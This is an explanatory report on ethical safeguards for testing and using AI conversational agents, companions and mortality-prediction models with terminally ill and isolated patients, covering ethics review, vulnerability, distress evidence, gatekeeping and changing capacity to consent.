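# Ethical safeguards for using AI with terminally ill and isolated patients

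## AI tools used near the end of life and who oversees them

A terminal illness is one that doctors expect to cause death, usually within months. Palliative care relieves symptoms and distress in seriously ill people. It can start at any stage, alongside treatment meant to cure, so many people who receive it are not dying. Hospice care is palliative care for people who will probably die soon, usually after treatment meant to cure has stopped. Ahmad, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care*, interviewed staff at a hospice in the North West of England that has 15 beds, outpatient clinics, a community service and support for bereaved families.

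People who propose AI for the seriously ill usually start from the shortage of palliative care. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Care of Terminally Ill Patients* (Gonçalves, Gaudencio and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization atlas estimating that around 60 million people a year need palliative care and only 12% of them get it. *Palliative medicine in 2050* (Wakefield, Perrott and colleagues, 2026) projects that another 160,000 people a year will need it in England and Wales by 2040.

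Isolation is a separate condition from terminal illness. An isolated person has little contact with other people, while a lonely person feels that their contact is inadequate, and someone can be either without being the other. A woman with weeks to live who shares a house with her children is terminally ill but not isolated, though she may be lonely. A healthy widower of eighty who goes a week at a time without speaking to anyone is isolated. If his heart begins to fail and still no one calls, he is both isolated and dying. Evidence that a chatbot helps the healthy widower therefore doesn't show that it is safe for the dying woman.

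Software now reaches people in all of these situations, sometimes without anyone having examined it first. Whether a committee reviews it before patients encounter it often has little to do with the software itself.

### Five uses of technology

Conversational agents are programs that talk with people by voice or text. Some ask patients about their symptoms or the care they would want if they got worse. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested one such voice agent, ED GOAL-AI, with 55 older adults in a hospital emergency department. It runs on a language model, the kind of AI that generates text, and asks patients five questions, from what a good day looks like to what would matter most if time became short.

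An AI companion is a conversational agent that someone uses for an ongoing social relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose chatbot also counts if someone uses it this way. Companies market AI companions to the general public, and an isolated person may talk to one every day without a clinician knowing.

AI models that predict death use a patient's records (diagnoses, test results, past admissions) to estimate the chance that the patient will die within a set period. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* that developers most often choose six months or a year. These models do not hold conversations. A clinician typically receives the estimate as a prompt to talk with the patient or call in the palliative care team.

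A digital copy of a patient is a program that imitates the person, built from their messages, recordings and photographs, so that relatives can keep talking to it after the patient dies. Wakefield and colleagues include avatars and "digital immortality" in a growing "grief tech" and expect ethical problems as well as continued connection. A copy that composes new sentences uses AI, unlike a video message that a dying father records for his daughter.

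A video link lets a patient see and hear a human clinician who is somewhere else, and a telepresence robot does the same on wheels. Neither needs AI, although a robot may use some to steer. *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* (Silva-Ferreira, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 articles, the oldest of which dates from 2002 and describes a videophone that ran over ordinary analogue telephone lines.

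Programmes with and without AI can look similar at the bedside. In the original ED GOAL programme, which did not use AI, nurses spoke to emergency patients through a tablet that research staff held. Rahman and colleagues kept the tablet but replaced the nurse with software.

### Research, clinical care and consumer products

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. Its members check whom the researchers will approach and what they will tell them, what could go wrong and who will step in if it does, and where the data will end up. They weigh the risks to participants against what researchers could learn, on the principle in the Declaration of Helsinki that participants' welfare comes before new knowledge. They can demand changes, reject the study, or halt one already running.

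All of this applies only if the activity counts as research. The US federal rule, as published by the Social Security Administration, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an activity qualifies therefore depends on its purpose. A nurse who asks a patient about her fears to plan the patient's care is not doing research, but she would be if she asked a hundred patients the same questions in order to publish what patients in general fear. Marshall University's guidance for its researchers also gives a definition from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, under which research is an experiment that involves a "test article", such as a new device, and at least one human subject.

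Both definitions leave gaps. The general federal rule protects living individuals, so a company that builds a copy of a dead man from his messages is not doing research on him under the rule, though it may be doing research on his widow. The rule also applies mainly to studies that the federal government funds or conducts, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it more widely. A company that experiments on its own users with its own money can therefore do what any scientist would call research without review by an ethics board, unless the FDA's rules or another law require it. Other countries' rules differ.

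Outside research, patients encounter AI tools in two other settings, clinical care and consumer purchases. When a hospital adopts a tool for everyday use, with no aim of producing general knowledge, the activity is clinical care. Professional duties and the hospital's own management govern it, and an ethics committee does not have to review it. When a patient downloads an app at home, the activity is a purchase, and product law and the app store's terms govern it.

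ED GOAL-AI shows how much can hang on the setting. An institutional review board approved the study. Research staff confirmed with the treating clinicians that each patient was eligible, got the clinician's permission to approach, explained the study and obtained verbal consent, and they enrolled only people with the capacity to give it. A staff member stayed in the room throughout. If a patient became distressed or the software failed badly, the session could stop and a physician with training in these conversations would take over. Forty-nine of the 55 patients finished, in about four and a half minutes on average. In one early session the software came out with diagnostic statements, which its instructions forbade. Rahman and colleagues traced the early technical faults to the way the program stored the recent conversation, and saw no more of them after a repair. (The patients were mostly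 not dying, or not known to be: 20 qualified through a serious illness such as heart failure or metastatic cancer, and 35 through their age.)

The researchers then released their language model to the public. Anyone may download it, build it into an app and offer it to the same patient at home. She would be using the same model without the clinician's permission, the person in the room or the physician on call, and no ethics committee would have to approve this use.

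Most patients with a phone already have access to a chatbot. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (2026) cites figures showing that around 22% of US adults say they occasionally use AI chatbots for health care, and that more than 40 million people a day look for health information through ChatGPT. Neither figure counts terminally ill people separately, but both presumably include some.

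To interview six hospice professionals about AI, Ahmad and colleagues needed approval from the University of Liverpool's ethics committee and the hospice's research governance group, as well as written consent from each participant. An app that discusses death with the same hospice's patients at any hour needs none of this. Ethics committees exist because researchers use participants for other people's benefit, whereas a customer who downloads an app is, at least nominally, pursuing her own ends. Ethics review therefore depends on an activity's purpose, which is a poor guide to its risks. A false or careless statement about a patient's prognosis does her the same harm in either setting.

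### How far AI has entered palliative care

The broadest recent count comes from Zaidi and colleagues, who searched six databases up to February 2026 and found 121 studies that apply machine learning (AI that learns patterns from data) to palliative care. They sorted the studies by main purpose:

| Main purpose | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting death or survival | 51 | 42.1% |
| Predicting use of health services | 25 | 20.7% |
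| Assessing symptoms and grouping patients | 20 | 16.5% |
| Analysing communication and clinical notes | 16 | 13.2% |
| Supporting clinical decisions and quality of care | 6 | 5.0% |
| Other | 3 | 2.5% |

The software in the fourth row's studies mostly searches medical records for signs that a clinician has communicated with a patient, such as a note about the goals of care, rather than communicating with patients itself. Large language models appear in only a handful of the 121 studies, mainly to sort or extract information from clinical text. Zaidi and colleagues mention a conversational agent that collected patients' own reports of their quality of life, but that was a feasibility study.

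Most studies of these tools also did not test them in live use. Eighty of the 121 studies tested a model only on data from the developers' own source, and another 20 tested one on data from elsewhere. The other 21 (17.4%) tested a tool with patients or clinicians in real time. Only nine studies took place in hospices or home palliative care, and 105 did not address whether the model works equally well for different groups of people.

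Where prediction has reached the clinic, software usually selects the patients and a person holds the conversation. *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care* (Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 studies of AI in real-world use. The largest was a randomised trial with 20,506 patients at any stage of cancer. A model estimated each patient's risk of death, and clinicians received a nudge to hold a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about what a seriously ill patient values, fears and wants from care. (Definitions of "seriously ill" vary. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (2025), a trial of nurse-led conversations, uses an expected survival of under a year.) In the cancer trial, the odds of such a conversation roughly doubled, and the odds of receiving cancer drugs near the end of life fell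 to about a quarter. This is strong evidence that a prediction can change what clinicians do, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when software holds the conversation.

Patients use a few of the tools themselves. One of the 15 studies was a trial of a phone app that used AI to guide 112 people with advanced cancer in managing their pain. Those who used it reported average pain of 2.99 on a ten-point scale, against 4.05 in the comparison group, though their broader quality of life did not differ. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (Jeong, Cha and Suh, 2026) reviewed studies of chatbots that use a language model to hold a conversation with cancer patients or relatives caring for them. From 1,752 records, it included eight studies, most of which were about building a prototype. None was specific to people near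 death, and two dealt with patients in the first year after diagnosis.

Reviews with different scopes found largely similar uses of AI. *The Technologies, Applicability, and Trade-Offs of AI in Palliative Care* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies on older adults, nearly all of which predict an outcome or extract information from records. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities of AI in End-of-Life Palliative Care* (García Abejas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) placed two of its 29 studies under communication and emotional support. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (Arioz, Allsop and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI could be used to identify patients whom a clinician ought to approach about advance care planning, in which people decide ahead of time what treatment they would accept. Even the chatbots in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Palliative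 Care Communication* (2025) include one proposed for coaching an inexperienced clinician, who would hold a hard conversation using phrases the software suggests. Some studies appear in more than one of these reviews, so the counts should not be added together.

All such tallies have two limitations. First, they use the label "AI" loosely. The 57 articles in Silva-Ferreira and colleagues' review of "AI-based technologies" include articles on a training CD-ROM, a telephone advice line and an educational DVD. Second, published research lags behind practice. Most of the hospice staff whom Ahmad and colleagues interviewed had never used AI at work, but the interviews took place in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the findings were published in December 2025. None of these counts include what patients and staff do with chatbots on their own phones.

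A committee's approval also does not mean that anyone thought hard about the AI. Peerawong and colleagues called the ethical discussion in their 15 studies "strikingly limited". Researchers typically reported that a board had approved the work and that patients had consented, but wrote little about what consent to an AI tool should involve. Some may have settled such questions and left them out of the article, but then other teams cannot learn from their reasoning.

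The rules for these tools are still under debate. The agenda for the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, a pair of webinars scheduled for 5 and 8 October 2026, included what a health system should do after a model flags a patient and what responsibilities it takes on when it gives patients an AI tool to use directly. The agenda also listed accountability, transparency, human oversight and equity as areas that need safeguards. The organisers, a standing roundtable on care for people with serious illness, said beforehand that they did not intend to make formal recommendations.

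## Vulnerability and the case against excluding dying patients

Committee members need to understand what puts a dying patient at risk before they can decide how to protect her in a chatbot study. In research ethics, vulnerability means a higher likelihood of being wronged or harmed. A patient can be wronged without being harmed, as when a researcher secretly records her conversation with a chatbot but she never finds out and nothing bad comes of it.

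Ethicists attribute a person's vulnerability either to the group they belong to or to their circumstances. Committees that take the group view have tended to exclude whole groups from research.

### From listed groups to changing circumstances

Under the group approach, a committee checks whether participants belong to any population on a list of vulnerable groups. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025), in *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, traced this idea through revisions of the best-known international code for medical research. The 2000 revision was the first to use the word, and it named five groups: people who are economically or medically disadvantaged, people who cannot give or refuse consent, people who may consent under duress, people who will not benefit personally, and people whose doctors combine research with their care. A hospice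 patient in a trial run by her own doctor could belong to three of these groups. Other international guidelines, from 2002, also counted nursing home residents and patients with incurable diseases.

A list of vulnerable groups is quick to use, but it groups together people who have little in common. A man with six months to live who still walks his dog every morning gets the same label as a man who can no longer lift a cup. Long lists also cover nearly everyone, so they don't help a committee decide whom to protect or from what. Lindholm and colleagues note that protecting a listed group often meant excluding it.

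The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* cut its list of vulnerable groups to two in 2008 and dropped it in 2013. Paragraph 19 of the current version (2024) instead describes people who are "in a situation of more vulnerability as research participants" because of factors that may be fixed or may change with context and time. Unlike earlier versions, it requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding such people against the harms of including them when they have distinctive health needs, because exclusion can perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage. Those who take part should receive "specifically considered support and protections".

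Jack Resneck, who chaired the group that drafted the revision, explained the change in remarks quoted by Lubell in *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*. He said contributors to the drafting meetings had argued that excluding vulnerable people by default left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge". His examples were women, children and racial and ethnic minorities, but the reasoning applies at least as well to dying patients.

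Paragraph 20 limits this: the study must respond to the group's own health needs, and the group must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include people in particularly vulnerable situations only if they cannot do the work with less vulnerable people, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage. For AI, this suggests testing what they can with healthy volunteers before involving patients. Healthy volunteers could have exposed the early storage faults in ED GOAL-AI, the voice agent for emergency patients, but could not have shown whether an exhausted man on morphine can follow the agent's questions.

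The two kinds of harm are hard to weigh because they fall on different people. A conversation that goes badly harms the participant immediately, while not running the study mainly harms later patients, whose clinicians will know less. Lindholm and colleagues argue that the Declaration blurs this difference between risks to individuals and disadvantages to groups. Participants' welfare also comes before new knowledge, so a committee can't accept serious harm to one patient in order to help a thousand others. The most workable reading is that researchers should add safeguards until the risk to each participant is small, and exclude people only when no safeguard can reduce the risk enough.

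### Layers of vulnerability in one patient

The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna offers a way to choose those safeguards. She describes vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire and lose "one by one", a phrase quoted in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, an article on the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research. Layers can overlap, and a layer can lie dormant until something triggers it, which Luna calls its stimulus condition. Some layers cascade, creating new layers or making existing ones worse.

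Her method identifies the layers of vulnerability and then ranks them. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* applies this method to research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV. It recommends judging each layer by how serious and how probable it is, and dealing most urgently with the gravest, including those that trigger other layers. Some sources of vulnerability and resilience became clear only after that research began, so a single assessment before approval isn't enough.

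Arthur is an invented patient, a 78-year-old retired bus driver with metastatic lung cancer. His doctors expect him to live about two months. He is in a hospice, takes morphine for pain, and has no visitors. A research team would like him to talk with a voice agent about what matters to him in the time he has left.

| Layer | What could set it off in this study | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A long consent form or a long session | Sessions of a few minutes, at an hour he chooses, which he can end without giving a reason |
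| Pain medication | A session when a recent dose has made him drowsy | A nurse checks how alert he is that day, and a researcher asks him to explain the study in his own words |
| Dependence on the care team | An invitation from the nurse who brings his morphine | Someone outside the team invites him and tells him that refusing will not affect his care |
| Fear | A question about dying that comes without warning | The agent asks permission before the subject comes up, he can skip it, and a trained person is close by |
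| Little time | A study that takes up his few good afternoons | Researchers collect only what they need and, if he agrees, pass his wishes to the care team the same day |
| No visitor who would notice a problem | Distress that begins after the session, when he is alone | A named member of staff looks in that evening and the next day, and can stop his participation |

Two of these safeguards come more or less directly from the World Medical Association's Declaration. When a patient depends on the researcher, it requires someone independent of that relationship to seek consent, and it forbids letting a refusal affect the patient's care. The check on alertness matters because medication can leave a patient unable to decide, sometimes for only a few hours.

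Arthur's lack of visitors should probably rank first because it leads to other problems. A daughter at the bedside would notice if he was too tired or confused to go on, or had stopped eating since the conversation. Gysels, Shipman and Higginson (2008), in *Is the qualitative research interview an acceptable medium for research*, describe a carer who sat in on a patient's interview and asked the researcher to skip the questions about the future. "I will have to pick up the pieces afterwards," she said. Nobody will do this for Arthur unless the study provides someone.

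Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A lengthy consent procedure may protect a patient from pressure but also use up the energy he needs for the study. Gysels and colleagues found that discussing the consent forms with very ill patients left less time for the interview, and they had to stop interviews with the frailest long before covering every topic. Some patients who were happy to talk were suspicious of the paperwork. Others were upset that they could hardly sign.

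Layers of vulnerability also change quickly. If a nurse adjusts Arthur's medication, he may be clear-headed within days. An estranged brother who starts visiting removes a layer, while a bad scan result adds one. A list of vulnerable groups would classify Arthur as "terminally ill" throughout these changes.

### The argument for exclusion

The argument for leaving dying patients out of research is that they are easily harmed, taking part will distress them, and they gain nothing from it, so nobody should ask them to participate.

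The claim that dying people are easily harmed is partly true. *Should end-of-life patients be enrolled as participants in clinical research* (Oriani, Fusi‐Schmidhauser and Guo, 2021) collected the arguments on both sides from 18 papers, most of them opinion pieces and similar commentary. Patients may agree out of desperation or to please a doctor who is also the investigator, and some mistake research for treatment. There is also evidence of physical frailty. In one study of home hospice patients, described in *Patient, caregiver, health professional and researcher views and experiences* (Gysels, Evans and Higginson, 2012), 16 of the 113 people who first agreed to take part dropped out or could not continue, and 28 of the 97 who finished needed help because of physical impairments.

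But how easily a dying patient is harmed depends on what the study involves. An experimental drug and a five-minute conversation carry different risks. It also depends on the patient. The researchers observed in *Navigating Ambiguity and Uncertainty in End-of-Life Care Research Practice* found that a conversation one patient enjoyed could be an ordeal for another. Vulnerability is therefore a reason to assess each patient and each study carefully. It would justify exclusion only if the safeguards could not work.

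One argument for excluding dying patients is that taking part will distress them. The largest direct test of this is *Talking with terminally ill patients and their caregivers about death* (Emanuel et al., 2004), a survey at six sites in the United States. Interviewers talked about death, dying and bereavement with 988 of 1,131 eligible patients, who had an estimated six months or less to live, and separately with 893 of 915 eligible caregivers. At the end, each person rated how stressful and how helpful the interview had been.

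| Rating of the first interview | Patients | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal of stress | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Some stress | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Little or no stress | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Very helpful | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| Somewhat helpful | 29.6% | 34.3% |
| Little or no help | 49.6% | 44.9% |

About one patient in eleven reported at least some stress, and roughly 19 reported a great deal. The odds of stress were 26% higher among patients in pain and about three times as high among those who found more personal meaning in dying. Second interviews, two to six months later, were slightly more stressful. Stress was unrelated to how helpful patients found the interview, so a patient could find it hard and still value it. Emanuel and colleagues concluded that review boards should not restrict such surveys in advance without reliable evidence of harm.

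Gysels and colleagues held longer and looser conversations. In 2005 and 2006 they interviewed 76 patients and 28 carers in London for two studies, one on breathlessness and one on cancer. The interviews lasted from 40 minutes to two and a half hours and ended by asking whether the experience had been distressing or helpful. Nobody said it had caused distress, although some patients found the future the hardest subject. Almost all the carers who spoke to the researcher alone cried, and some needed a break, but every one of them wanted to continue and none later called the interview distressing. Tears are therefore a poor measure of harm. (Most of these patients came from outpatient clinics, so the study says less about people in their last days.)

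Later work mostly agrees, though a minority of participants fare worse. One of the 20 studies that Gysels, Evans and Higginson reviewed found that 75% of hospital inpatients with terminal cancer felt no burden from research interviews and questionnaires, and that discussing death was the most distressing part. In another, 22% of relatives reported distress. *A Scoping Review of Participant Motivations, Benefits, and Burdens in End-of-Life Research* (Wallace, Wladkowski and colleagues, 2024) identified 24 more recent studies in which many participants reported more benefit than burden.

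Some evidence comes from trials of treatment very close to death, where relatives have to speak for the patient. *When a dying patient is asked to participate* (Van Esch and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 104 relatives after a drug trial on death rattle, the noisy breathing that can come in the last hours. About a fifth thought taking part had burdened the patient at least a little. *Bereaved informal carers' experience of an interventional clinical research project* (White, Connolly and Davies, 2025) interviewed 15 relatives after a trial of fluids in the last days of life. None felt the trial had disrupted care, and three suspected the patient had received extra attention because of it.

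All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part, and those who expect to find a conversation unbearable are likely to refuse it. The relatives in White and colleagues' study had volunteered twice, first by returning a postal survey and then by offering to say more. In interview research by Gysels's team, 21 of 51 cancer patients declined. The problem is smaller in the American survey, where only 143 eligible patients were not interviewed. Even if all of them would have found the interview greatly stressful, the share reporting a great deal of stress would rise only to about 14%. That calculation leaves out patients who were never listed as eligible.

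A second weakness is that participants gave their ratings at the end of the interview, when they may have been polite. Gysels, Shipman and Higginson acknowledged that they could not tell whether distress set in after the researcher left. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that talking about death distresses dying people in general, but it doesn't show that such talk is harmless for a particular patient, especially one who would have declined to take part.

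Dying patients can benefit modestly from taking part in research, though they rarely benefit from the results because most will die before anyone puts the findings into practice. Nearly half of the patients in the American survey found the interview at least somewhat helpful, while the rest reported little or no help. Relatives in the fluids trial described a sense of purpose during a terrible time.

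Patients as a group lose a good deal if nobody studies them. Oriani and colleagues give the example of ketamine, which doctors added to other drugs for chronic pain until a placebo-controlled trial found no net benefit. Excluding dying patients from AI research may do more harm, because patients can't get a new drug until regulators approve it, but a dying person with a phone can already talk to a chatbot. If she is excluded from research on chatbots, she can still use one, but no researcher will be watching and its developers will learn nothing from what goes wrong.

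Even if all three premises were true of many patients, they would not justify a rule against asking dying patients to take part, because patients who are asked can refuse. In *Recruitment, follow-up and survival in an 11-country cohort study*, Schelin, Hedman and colleagues (2025) invited 3,065 people whose death within six months would not have surprised clinicians, and 1,509 agreed. About half refused, which suggests that many of these patients felt able to say no.

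Patients who don't know they are dying could learn it from an invitation to a study of dying patients. Schelin and colleagues therefore approached only patients who already knew that their life expectancy was limited. With this precaution, patients who know their prognosis can still decide for themselves whether to take part.

### Gatekeeping

Many eligible patients never get to decide whether to join a study because clinicians, relatives or committees prevent them from being asked. This is called gatekeeping. *A systematic review of reasons for gatekeeping in palliative care research* (Kars et al., 2016) drew on 30 papers and also identified managers and researchers as gatekeepers. The most common reason was fear of burdening vulnerable patients. Others included the difficulty of disclosing how ill a patient was, doubts about the study's quality, and logistics. Some staff felt they lacked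 the skills to invite a very sick person.

Clinicians usually exclude dying patients informally. Some of those interviewed for *Views of healthcare professionals on recruiting to a psychosocial randomised controlled trial* avoided patients who were "looking pretty sick", and one avoided people with difficult personalities. One suggested that a researcher who came in "blind", knowing nothing about the patient, might simply ask and accept the answer. Relatives can block an invitation because they want to spare the patient or themselves. According to Gysels and colleagues, ethics committees often judge interview studies by criteria meant for experiments and assume patients are vulnerable without evidence of what harms them.

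Staff may keep patients out of research even if they believe patients have the right to choose. *Conducting Research in Palliative Care as Viewed by Interprofessional Care Teams* (Roux, Pautex and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a palliative care division in Geneva, in which 39 of 45 respondents agreed at least partly that patients with capacity should decide for themselves about research. Yet 10 of 49 felt that patients need to be left alone, and 16 of 48 expected families to be reluctant. Fewer than half of the staff replied, and those who did were probably keener on research than their colleagues.

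The best reason for gatekeeping is that clinicians know things that researchers don't. A nurse knows who slept badly, who is in pain this morning and who heard yesterday that the treatment had failed. This knowledge helps in judging the risk, since pain raised the odds of stress in the American survey. The nurse will also still be there if the conversation upsets the patient after the researcher has gone home. Some of the reassuring results may exist because gatekeepers excluded the patients most likely to suffer, so low distress among the patients they let through doesn't prove that nobody needed to be excluded.

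Concern about burdening patients can justify a clinician's refusal to let researchers approach someone who had terrible news yesterday, if the researchers can come back on Friday. It doesn't justify excluding every patient indefinitely because "our patients have enough to deal with." A study can allow the first kind of refusal and discourage the second by asking clinicians to give a reason each time, recording it, and setting a date to ask again. It should also publish the number of refusals. Schelin and colleagues reported that 808 patients who could have been invited were not, for unrecorded reasons, and gatekeeping may account for some of them.

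Asking early also helps. One relative in White and colleagues' study found it odd that nobody had asked the patient a couple of days sooner, when "she would have been able to answer herself". Staff who wait for a better moment may end up leaving the decision to someone else.

### From a human interviewer to an AI

In almost all of this research, a person asked the questions or wrote the questionnaire. How far the findings apply to a conversational agent depends on what made the interviews tolerable.

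Most people with advanced illness who agree to discuss death can do so without much distress, and an ethics committee that rejects an AI study simply because it mentions dying is ignoring that evidence. The findings carry over well to AI studies if patients were responding to the subject matter. The American survey is the closer precedent for a scripted agent because its interviews were structured. But a language model also composes its own replies, so even with a fixed list of questions it can cause distress that no human interviewer would have caused.

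The published distress figures include the effect of the interviewer's skill. If that skill explains the figures, they apply much less to an AI interviewer. Participants in Gysels, Shipman and Higginson's study praised a researcher who was empathic, interested and not judgmental. She asked permission before discussing the future. When carers cried, she stopped, checked how they were and let them decide whether to go on. When a man began to tell his story instead of signing the form, she put the form away until he had finished. An AI agent that receives only a transcript cannot see a patient's face, and it may treat a long silence as the end of an answer and move on to the next question. Developers would have to build and test each of the researcher's abilities.

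Interviewers may not need to be in the room with terminally ill patients. Pollock, Caswell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 such patients during the COVID-19 pandemic for *‘Beyond the Reach of Palliative Care’*, 11 by phone or video and one by email. None of the patients paused or ended the interview. However, the interviewers were experienced with sensitive subjects and alert to signs of distress, and the patients had first read material asking them to consider how they would feel. This is evidence that patients can manage a remote interview when the interviewer is attentive.

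Patients' stated preferences offer some support both for and against having them talk to an AI. In three of the studies that Gysels, Evans and Higginson reviewed, patients preferred to talk face to face, but they were comparing this with the alternatives of the time, which did not include AI. Three other papers found a benefit in talking to someone outside the patients' daily care, to whom they could open up. An AI might offer the same benefit, but probably not if patients know that their nurses will read the transcript.

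Of the studies described so far, ED GOAL-AI comes closest to a direct test, though most of its patients were not known to be dying. Its results support trying such an agent with dying patients under the same conditions, including a member of staff in the room, but not leaving Arthur alone with it. A first study with patients like him should keep a trained person within reach and ask about distress again the next day, which most of the interview research did not do. That person can be less closely involved later if the next-day answers show that patients come to no harm.

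## Capacity that changes as illness advances

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. ED GOAL-AI enrolled only people who had capacity, and they were unlikely to lose it during a session because each one took minutes. But in a study that follows dying people for months, many participants who gave valid consent at the start will later lose the capacity to consent.

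A patient can have capacity for one decision but not another. Arthur, the invented hospice patient with lung cancer, may be able to decide at ten in the morning whether to talk to a voice agent that day, but not whether a university may keep the recordings for ten years. By four in the afternoon, drowsy from morphine, he may be unable to decide either. According to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act*, guidance for researchers in England and Wales, a loss of capacity may be temporary. The researcher is responsible for assessing capacity, with advice from care professionals as appropriate.

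### The tests of capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if a problem with the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Failing one part is enough. American assessors more often look for understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself, which English assessors usually consider part of weighing.

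| Ability | What Arthur must do | A sign that he can't |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp that the voice is software, that this is research and that he may refuse | He thinks refusing will cost him his morphine |
| Retaining | Hold on to those facts until he has decided | He asks who is speaking three times during the explanation |
| Appreciating | See that the facts apply to him | He agrees that talk of dying upsets some patients but insists he is not ill |
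| Weighing or reasoning | Compare the study with what matters to him | He wants nobody to hear his voice and sees no conflict with a recording |
| Communicating | Make a choice known by speech, writing, a nod or a blink | He gives no consistent answer by any method |

Assessors can easily underestimate a patient who cannot communicate. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes unresponsive intensive-care patients who could control a computer tone through EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Controlling a tone is much simpler than weighing a decision, but the technique may eventually let doctors put questions to some patients who now seem unreachable.

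A patient who agrees to a study does not necessarily have capacity. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* (Evans, Yorganci and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with 11 Norwegian stroke patients whom doctors had invited into a trial. Most did not understand why the trial assigned treatments at random. They agreed mainly because they depended on the doctor, needed to trust someone, or mistook the information about the study for a recommendation. An odd refusal does not prove incapacity either. English law presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise, and it protects their right to make unwise decisions.

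A calm patient may also lack capacity. Some confused patients are quiet and sleepy and nod at whatever they are told. A patient who cries throughout the explanation may still understand all of it.

A diagnosis doesn't settle the matter either. In another study that Evans and colleagues reviewed, 415 older people took a ten-question true-or-false test about a low-risk study. Everyone with no dementia or very mild dementia got at least eight answers right, as did 92% of those with mild dementia and 67% of those with moderate dementia. A rule that excluded everyone with moderate dementia would have shut out two people who understood the basics for every one who didn't. (The test measured understanding only, so some of those who passed may still have been unable to weigh the decision.)

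How researchers explain a study also affects who passes. In one American study, 28% of 208 hospital patients aged 50 or over understood everything the first time a researcher read them a simplified consent form. After the researchers went back over whatever each person had missed, 98% did. Dutch researchers let geriatric patients try a study for a week before asking for full consent, and average scores on ten questions rose from 5.0 to 7.0. A trial week suits conversational agents well, since people who have talked to one for a few days have a better idea of what they are agreeing to. But a multimedia explanation did not improve the capacity scores of people with Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because they forgot it too quickly.

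### Delirium, sedation and fatigue

Delirium is sudden confusion that develops over hours or days, often comes and goes, and makes it hard to pay attention. Infection, dehydration, organ failure and medicines can all cause it, and it is common in the last days of life. A delirious patient may talk sensibly at breakfast and not know where she is by the evening. Doctors can treat some of the causes, so a patient who lacks capacity on Monday may regain it by Thursday.

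Sedation can be a side effect of pain relief or the purpose of a treatment, as when a doctor gives a drug to calm a patient whose distress nothing else relieves. Capacity may return when the dose wears off or a doctor reduces it, but it won't return if the patient needs deep sedation until death.

Fatigue is easier to miss. An exhausted man may understand each sentence but lose track of the explanation, and then say yes to end the conversation. In an intensive-care trial that Evans and colleagues reviewed, most patients approached felt too tired to read the study information or could not concentrate on it. Some felt unable to refuse and kept asking the researcher to come back later. If a patient asks this twice, the researcher should probably treat it as a refusal.

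With all three, a good result in the morning is a poor guide to the patient's capacity that afternoon. Software that relies only on the patient's voice can also misjudge capacity, because weakness can slur the speech of someone who is thinking clearly, and a confused person can still speak fluently.

### Consent before and after a patient loses capacity

Researchers have several ways to include people whose capacity may change. They often combine them.

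In process consent, researchers explain the study and obtain consent at the start, then check and renew that consent throughout. Before each later session, the researcher reminds the participant what the study is, checks that he still understands it and asks whether he wants to carry on. She also watches for reluctance during the session. This works well for someone who can decide when asked, even if he will have forgotten by next week, but it stops working once he can no longer decide.

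In advance consent, a patient who still has capacity decides whether to join research that may take place after she loses it. The researcher describes a specific future study and records what the patient would accept, and the patient names someone to consult later. If she loses capacity, the team checks that the study still matches what she agreed to and that she isn't resisting it. However, researchers have to ask many people about an event that may never happen. In a trial of two drugs for death rattle, 58 of 107 eligible patients gave advance consent but only 15 eventually entered the trial. Evans and colleagues describe the process as emotionally draining for patients.

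If a patient has already lost capacity, researchers in England and Wales consult a relative or friend, called a consultee. They explain the study and ask whether the patient should take part and what the patient would probably have wanted. The consultee advises but does not consent on the patient's behalf. This can work very close to death. A feasibility trial of fluids for cancer patients in their last days enrolled 200 of 219 eligible people. Of those enrolled, 16 consented for themselves, relatives or friends advised on 161, and professionals advised on 23.

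In other systems a surrogate decides and signs the form. The explanation is much the same, but the surrogate's permission replaces the patient's consent.

Some emergency and intensive-care researchers enrol patients first and seek consent afterwards, which is called deferred consent. This makes sense when treatment can't wait and the patient will probably recover. It doesn't suit chatbot conversations with dying patients, because the conversation can wait and the patient may never recover enough to say whether they agree to it.

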